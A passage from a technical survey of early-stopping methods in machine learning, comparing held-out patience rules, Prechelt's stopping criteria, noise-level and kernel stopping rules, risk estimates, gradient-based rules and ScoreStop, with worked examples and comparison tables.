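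When a model has several purposes, the best epoch can differ from one measurement to another. In one comparison by Ruan and colleagues, held-out perplexity was lowest at epoch 2 and held-out accuracy was highest at epoch 9. The epoch 9 model scored higher on familiar kinds of problems (53.0% against 51.7%) but lower on unfamiliar ones (67.9% against 70.6%). Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing the most accurate model whose perplexity stays within a set limit. How strict that limit should be depends on how much the unfamiliar problems matter.

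## Choosing the stopping point from data

A learner usually estimates the best stopping time by tracking the loss on a held-out set. It can instead train on every example and choose the stopping point from the training loss or its gradient, but this requires stronger assumptions about the noise, the model or the path of training.

### Held-out loss with patience

A patience rule has one setting, the number of epochs T that training may continue without progress:

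1. After each epoch, compute the held-out loss, and save the parameters if it is the lowest so far.
2. Stop when T epochs in a row have brought no new minimum, or when the run reaches its maximum length.
3. Return the saved parameters.

The rule needs held-out examples that resemble future data and played no part in training. Near-copies of training examples break this condition, because their loss keeps falling while the model memorises the originals. The patience period can also end before the held-out loss reaches a lower minimum, which under double descent can come thousands of epochs after the first.

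The classic comparison of stopping rules is Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, from the 1990s. Prechelt trained small networks on 12 real data sets in 1,296 runs and recorded where each of 14 rules would have stopped. GL rules stop when the held-out loss exceeds its lowest value so far by a given percentage. UP rules stop when the held-out loss has risen in each of a given number of successive five-epoch intervals. PQ rules divide the percentage excess used in GL rules by a measure of how fast the training loss is falling, so they wait longer when it is falling quickly. Every rule returns the parameters with the lowest held-out loss up to the stop.

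| Rule | Training time (GL 2% = 1) | Test error (GL 2% = 1) | Runs in which it found the lowest held-out loss of all 14 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, 2 rises | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL, 2% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| GL, 5% | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ, ratio of 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP, 8 rises | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

The slowest rules took about four times as long as the fastest and lowered the test error by about 4%. One of Prechelt's held-out curves, for example, had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, and the lowest was at epoch 205. A rule that stopped soon after the first deep minimum, which was at epoch 45, would have missed the lowest one.

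How well patience works also depends on the measure being monitored. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained small networks on 26 tabular data sets for up to 20,000 epochs, and ResNet-50 on two sets of photographs. They compared a patience of 20 epochs with choosing the best checkpoint (a saved version of the parameters) after the full run. No measure was best in every case, but after the full run, choosing by the measure that mattered in the end, such as accuracy, often worked as well as or better than choosing by held-out loss. With patience, it could do considerably worse than held-out loss.

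A likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps. The smallest data set used by Apicella and colleagues left about 135 examples for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of 0.7 percentage points. It can easily stay level for 20 epochs while the model is still improving, and they count a tie as no improvement. The right measure to watch also depends on the model's purpose, as the fine-tuning experiments showed.

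### The lowest reading is too low

A held-out set is also a finite sample. If the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.7 across examples and the set has 5,000 examples, each measurement of the held-out loss has a standard error of 0.7/√5,000, or about 0.01.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have the same expected loss and their measured losses have independent errors of this size. The lowest of 20 standard normal values averages −1.87, so the lowest measured loss is on average 0.019 too low. With 200 checkpoints, it is on average 0.027 too low.

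In practice, the errors are correlated because all checkpoints are evaluated on the same held-out examples, and an unusually hard set raises every reading. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.9, only a tenth of the error variance is specific to each checkpoint, and the bias for 20 checkpoints shrinks to 0.019·√0.1, or 0.006. The shared error also cancels when the learner compares two checkpoints. The difference between their readings has a standard error of only 0.0045, which makes the comparison more precise than either reading alone.

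Choosing among equally good checkpoints does not harm the model, but it makes the reported loss too low. Prechelt overlooks this in the example with 16 minima. Continuing to epoch 205 lowered the held-out loss by 1.1%, and Prechelt expects the loss on new data to fall by the same amount, reasoning that the held-out loss is unbiased. It is unbiased for a checkpoint chosen in advance, but not for one chosen from many because its held-out loss was the lowest.

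An unbiased estimate of performance therefore has to come from a separate test set that played no part in training or selection. Someone who compares ten finished models on this test set and publishes the best score has used it as another held-out set for selection, so that score is biased too. Apicella and colleagues introduce a similar bias by measuring each stopping rule against the best test score anywhere on the run. That best score is partly luck, so their results overstate how much performance a poor rule loses.

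### Retraining on all the data

After using the held-out set to choose a stopping time, the learner can return its examples to the training set and train again from the start for that long. Prechelt recommends this for real applications. It helps most when data are scarce and the held-out set is a large share of them. Prechelt's experiments used half of each data set for training and a quarter for validation, so retraining this way would have given the network 50% more examples. Even with the 7% split that Amari and colleagues found best for 100 parameters, having fewer training examples accounts for about half of the extra error from stopping with a held-out set.

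The second run has no held-out set to check it, so retraining is safest if several runs with different random seeds agree on the stopping time. The learner must also decide whether to reuse the first run's number of steps or its number of epochs. In least squares with a fixed model, the best stopping time grows only as the logarithm of the number of examples, so the same number of full-batch steps is nearly right. In the repeated-text experiments of Lovelace and colleagues, the best number of epochs rose with the amount of text, so a language model should get at least as many epochs as before.

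### Stopping at the noise level

The discrepancy principle, from the study of inverse problems, stops training when the mean squared residual falls to the noise level. It is the squared-error counterpart of Wu and colleagues' rule for logistic regression.

Stankewitz (2022), in *Early stopping for L2-boosting in high-dimensional linear models*, analyses the principle for orthogonal matching pursuit. Each step of this method adds the input that correlates most strongly with the residuals, then refits least squares on all the inputs chosen so far. Apart from a cross term, the mean squared residual is

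noise in the sample − noise already fitted + signal still missing

It reaches the noise level when the last two terms are equal, which is a sensible compromise. Stankewitz's threshold after m steps is the estimated noise level plus C·m·log p/n, where p is the number of inputs and C is a constant.

With probability tending to one, the squared error at the training inputs is then at most the sum of three terms: seven times the error at the best step, a term of order m·log p/n for that step, and the error in the noise estimate. The last term can be the largest. It is measured against the average squared noise in this particular sample, which differs from σ² by about σ²·√(2/n) if the noise is normal. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, this difference is about 0.045, whereas least squares on ten relevant inputs would have an excess loss of 0.01. Knowing σ² exactly may therefore not be enough, and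 Stankewitz gives an estimator for the noise in the sample.

The rule's main advantage is speed, because it never computes the steps after the stopping point. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, the early-stopped versions took 20 to 50 seconds. Two established methods that search a whole path of models took 164 and 412 seconds and predicted about equally well.

With gradient descent, which shrinks all the parameters instead of selecting a few, the discrepancy principle tends to stop too early. In the example of 100 means, the best stopping point has 29% of the path remaining, but the training loss reaches the noise level with about 53% remaining. Stopping there gives an average excess loss of 9.3, compared with 7.1 at the best stopping point and 10 at the end of training. If every true mean were 1 instead of 0.5, the rule would give an excess loss of 14, which is worse than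 the 10 from training to the end. The parameters with the same training loss as θ⋆ form a sphere around the training optimum, and the path enters this sphere on the side facing the start, usually some distance from θ⋆.

For the similar boosting rule of Su and colleagues, the error guarantee covers only predictions at the training inputs.

### A stopping time for kernel regression

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Early Stopping and Non-parametric Regression*, derived a rule for kernel methods that balances fitted noise against missing signal before looking at the residuals. Its inputs are the noise variance σ², the step sizes, and the eigenvalues s₁, …, sₙ of the kernel matrix (the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, divided by n). With η for the sum of the step sizes so far, training stops at the last step before

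(σ²/n)·[min(1, ηs₁) + … + min(1, ηsₙ)] > 1/(4e²η)

The sum in brackets roughly counts the directions that training has learned, much like the effective size in least squares. The left side therefore measures the noise in the model. The right side is proportional to an upper bound on the remaining initial error, which shrinks as training continues.

For example, with eigenvalues 1/i², 10,000 examples, noise level σ = 1 and steps of size 1, the rule stops after 31 steps. If the user wrongly assumed that σ was 0.5, it would stop after 78.

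At the stopping time, the error is within a constant factor of the best worst-case rate for several common kernels. In the example, that rate is (σ²/n)^(2/3). If training continues forever with a kernel that can fit any labels, the average error at the training inputs stays above σ²/4. These guarantees assume that the target is in the chosen kernel's function class and has a norm of at most 1. The labels affect the stopping time only through the noise estimate, so the rule cannot adjust when the target is easier or harder than assumed.

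Raskutti and colleagues tested their stopping rule in simulations with 10 to 300 examples, estimating the noise from the data and averaging over 10,000 trials. With more than 50 examples, their rule had a lower error than stopping with a held-out set. The comparison put the held-out method at a disadvantage, because that method set aside half of the examples and stopped training at the first rise in loss. They also expect that a held-out set might work better if the kernel does not suit the target.

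### Correcting the training loss along the path

Another approach estimates the expected loss at every step and picks the lowest estimate. The correction that the training loss needs depends on how strongly the model has adapted to the labels. For squared error with normal noise, Charles Stein's unbiased risk estimate makes this exact:

estimated loss = training loss + (2σ²/n)·(sum of the sensitivities)

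The sensitivity of an example is the change in the model's prediction for it when its own label rises by one unit. In least squares, the sum of these sensitivities over the training examples starts at zero and grows to the number of parameters during training. Wang and colleagues calculated this gap for gradient flow.

In the example of 100 means, if the estimated vector has its typical squared length of 35, the estimated loss is lowest at a shrinkage factor of 1 − 10/35, or 0.71, which is the ideal value. With a single mean, the estimate is much less reliable because it uses one noisy number instead of 100.

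The formula gives the loss for new labels at the same inputs. The loss on new inputs can be much higher when the number of parameters is comparable with the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, 500 normally distributed input variables and a noise variance of 1, least squares trained to the end has an average training loss of 0.5. Adding 2·500/1,000 gives 1.5, but the expected loss on new inputs is 2.0. Multiplying every residual by 1/(1 − 500/1,000), which is 2, quadruples the training loss to the correct value of 2.0.

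Bellec and Tan (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*, developed a correction of this second kind for unfinished runs. Their estimate at step t is the mean square of a weighted sum of the residuals from all the steps so far. The weights depend on the algorithm and on how the data's influence carries over from each step to later ones. A user can compute them from the inputs and labels for gradient descent, its accelerated versions and several methods with penalties.

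For any fixed step, the estimate has an error of order 1/√n, so the step with the lowest estimate has close to the lowest expected loss among the steps considered. The obvious alternative, leaving out one example at a time, would require n parallel training runs. The proof assumes a linear relation, normal inputs and normal noise, so it does not cover neural networks. Bellec and Tan tested the method on simulated data.

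### When the remaining gradient looks like noise

Near the population optimum, the slope of the expected loss is almost zero, and what remains of the training gradient comes mostly from the chance selection of examples. Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, turned this into a rule. Let gₖ be the training gradient for parameter k, and let Vₖ be the variance of that gradient between examples. If the true slope were zero, gₖ² would average Vₖ/n. Training stops when the average of

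n·gₖ²/Vₖ

over all the parameters falls below 1. The rule needs no held-out set and no separate noise estimate, and computing the variances makes each backward pass of a neural network about 1.25 times as expensive.

With small batches, the batch size replaces n, and the signal becomes very weak. For batches of 128 from 40,000 examples, the ratio averages 1 where the full-data rule would stop and 0.997 at the training optimum. The learner therefore has to smooth the ratio over many steps to detect the difference.

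Mahsereci and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 200 examples from a breast cancer data set. When they held out 60 of these, the held-out loss fell throughout the run, so it gave no stopping point. Their gradient rule, applied while training on all 200, stopped somewhat early, but the test loss at that point was lower than any the model reached when trained on only 140. On MNIST, with a network of 12 million parameters and a reliable held-out set of 10,000 images, the two methods did about equally well in three runs with small batches. With full batches, the gradient rule stopped too early and had a test loss of 0.12 instead of 0.09.

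The rule assumes that the path passes a better point before it reaches the training optimum. When Mahsereci and colleagues chose starting points that violated this assumption, the rule stopped training too early. It has a similar weakness in the example of 100 means, where it stops at nearly the same point as the discrepancy principle.

They also tried freezing each parameter separately once its own ratio became small. By the end, about half of the MNIST network was frozen, and the test loss was comparable to that of ordinary training. *GradES* (2025) applies a related idea to transformers, freezing each weight matrix when its gradients indicate convergence while training continues on the others.

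### ScoreStop

Hines and Hines (2026), in *ScoreStop*, test the gradient on held-out examples instead. Their method is for gradient-boosted trees, which add one small decision tree at a time. Before adding a tree, the learner computes for each held-out example the slope sᵢ of its loss in the direction of that tree. The test statistic is

T = n·(average of sᵢ)² / (average of sᵢ²)

where n is the number of held-out examples. If the current model is the population optimum, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Training stops when T falls below a threshold.

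The recommended thresholds, 0.0025 to 0.01, are very small. Even at the population optimum, T falls below 0.01 only about 8% of the time, so training usually continues for some steps past it. The conventional 5% test, with a threshold of 3.84, would stop training as soon as the evidence for further progress became weak, which is usually too early.

Hines and Hines compared the rule with patience-based stopping in simulations with 2,000 training and 500 held-out examples. The stabilised version in the table tests the next tree and the previous one together and adjusts the threshold to match. The figures are median excess losses over 100 repetitions.

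| Rule | Regression | Classification | Ranking | Survival times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreStop, threshold 0.01 | 0.0485 | 0.0636 | 0.0155 | 0.0645 |
| ScoreStop, stabilised | 0.0477 | 0.0637 | 0.0152 | 0.0632 |
| Patience of 1 tree | 0.0513 | 0.0687 | 0.0322 | 0.0675 |
| Patience of 20 trees | 0.0473 | 0.0610 | 0.0196 | 0.0617 |
| Patience of 50 trees | 0.0473 | 0.0607 | 0.0167 | 0.0617 |

ScoreStop beat the shortest patience on all four tasks, but a patience of 20 or more did better on three of them. The exception was ranking, where the patience rule used a score that changes only when two items swap places. With a patience of 1, that rule typically kept a model with three trees. ScoreStop uses the training gradient, which changes smoothly. Results were similar on 13 real data sets, where ScoreStop was competitive with short patience.

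The chi-squared distribution holds for a single test, but the rule repeats the test on the same held-out examples, so Hines and Hines do not claim to control the overall probability of a wrong decision. They suggest that the method could extend to neural networks but tested it only on boosted trees.

### Comparing the rules

The best-supported rule for stopping a large network without a held-out set has no guarantee. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025) propose it in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*. They measure how closely each training example's final-layer gradient aligns with that layer's weights, then average this alignment, lowering the score if a few examples have extreme values. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of wrong labels, stopping by this score matched or beat most alternatives, including held-out sets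 of 1% and 10%. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, computing the score added 2.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 16 seconds for evaluating a 1% held-out set.

The theory behind the score concerns perfectly separable data, where gradients and weights gradually align. High alignment does not always mean a good model. In the intercept model with twenty identical labels, every gradient points in the direction of the parameter from the first step, even while the expected loss rises.

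| Rule | Held-out examples | Main assumption | Evidence on neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Yes | Held-out data resemble future data | Many kinds, including language models |
| Discrepancy principle | No | Accurate noise level | None in Stankewitz's study |
| Kernel rule of Raskutti and colleagues | No | Known noise level and suitable kernel | None |
| Risk estimate of Bellec and Tan | No | Linear relation, normal inputs and noise | None |
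| Gradient rule of Mahsereci and colleagues | No | The path passes a better point than its end | Up to 12 million parameters |
| ScoreStop | Yes | Enough held-out data for the chi-squared approximation | None |
| Alignment score of Hölzl and colleagues | No | Alignment tracks performance on new data | Image classifiers, including a vision transformer |

A held-out set takes up a smaller share of the data when data is plentiful. In the breast cancer experiment, it took 30% of the examples and was still too small to help. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, measured the loss of their language models on 4 million tokens, equal to 2% of their training text. For large networks with plenty of data, patience is therefore hard to improve on, since it uses little of the data and requires no model of the noise. Its main drawback is the extra training during the waiting period.

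In reinforcement learning, even a held-out measurement can be hard to interpret, because rewards are noisy and the effects of actions are delayed. According to the review *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), practitioners often stop instead after a fixed training budget or once average performance reaches a threshold.
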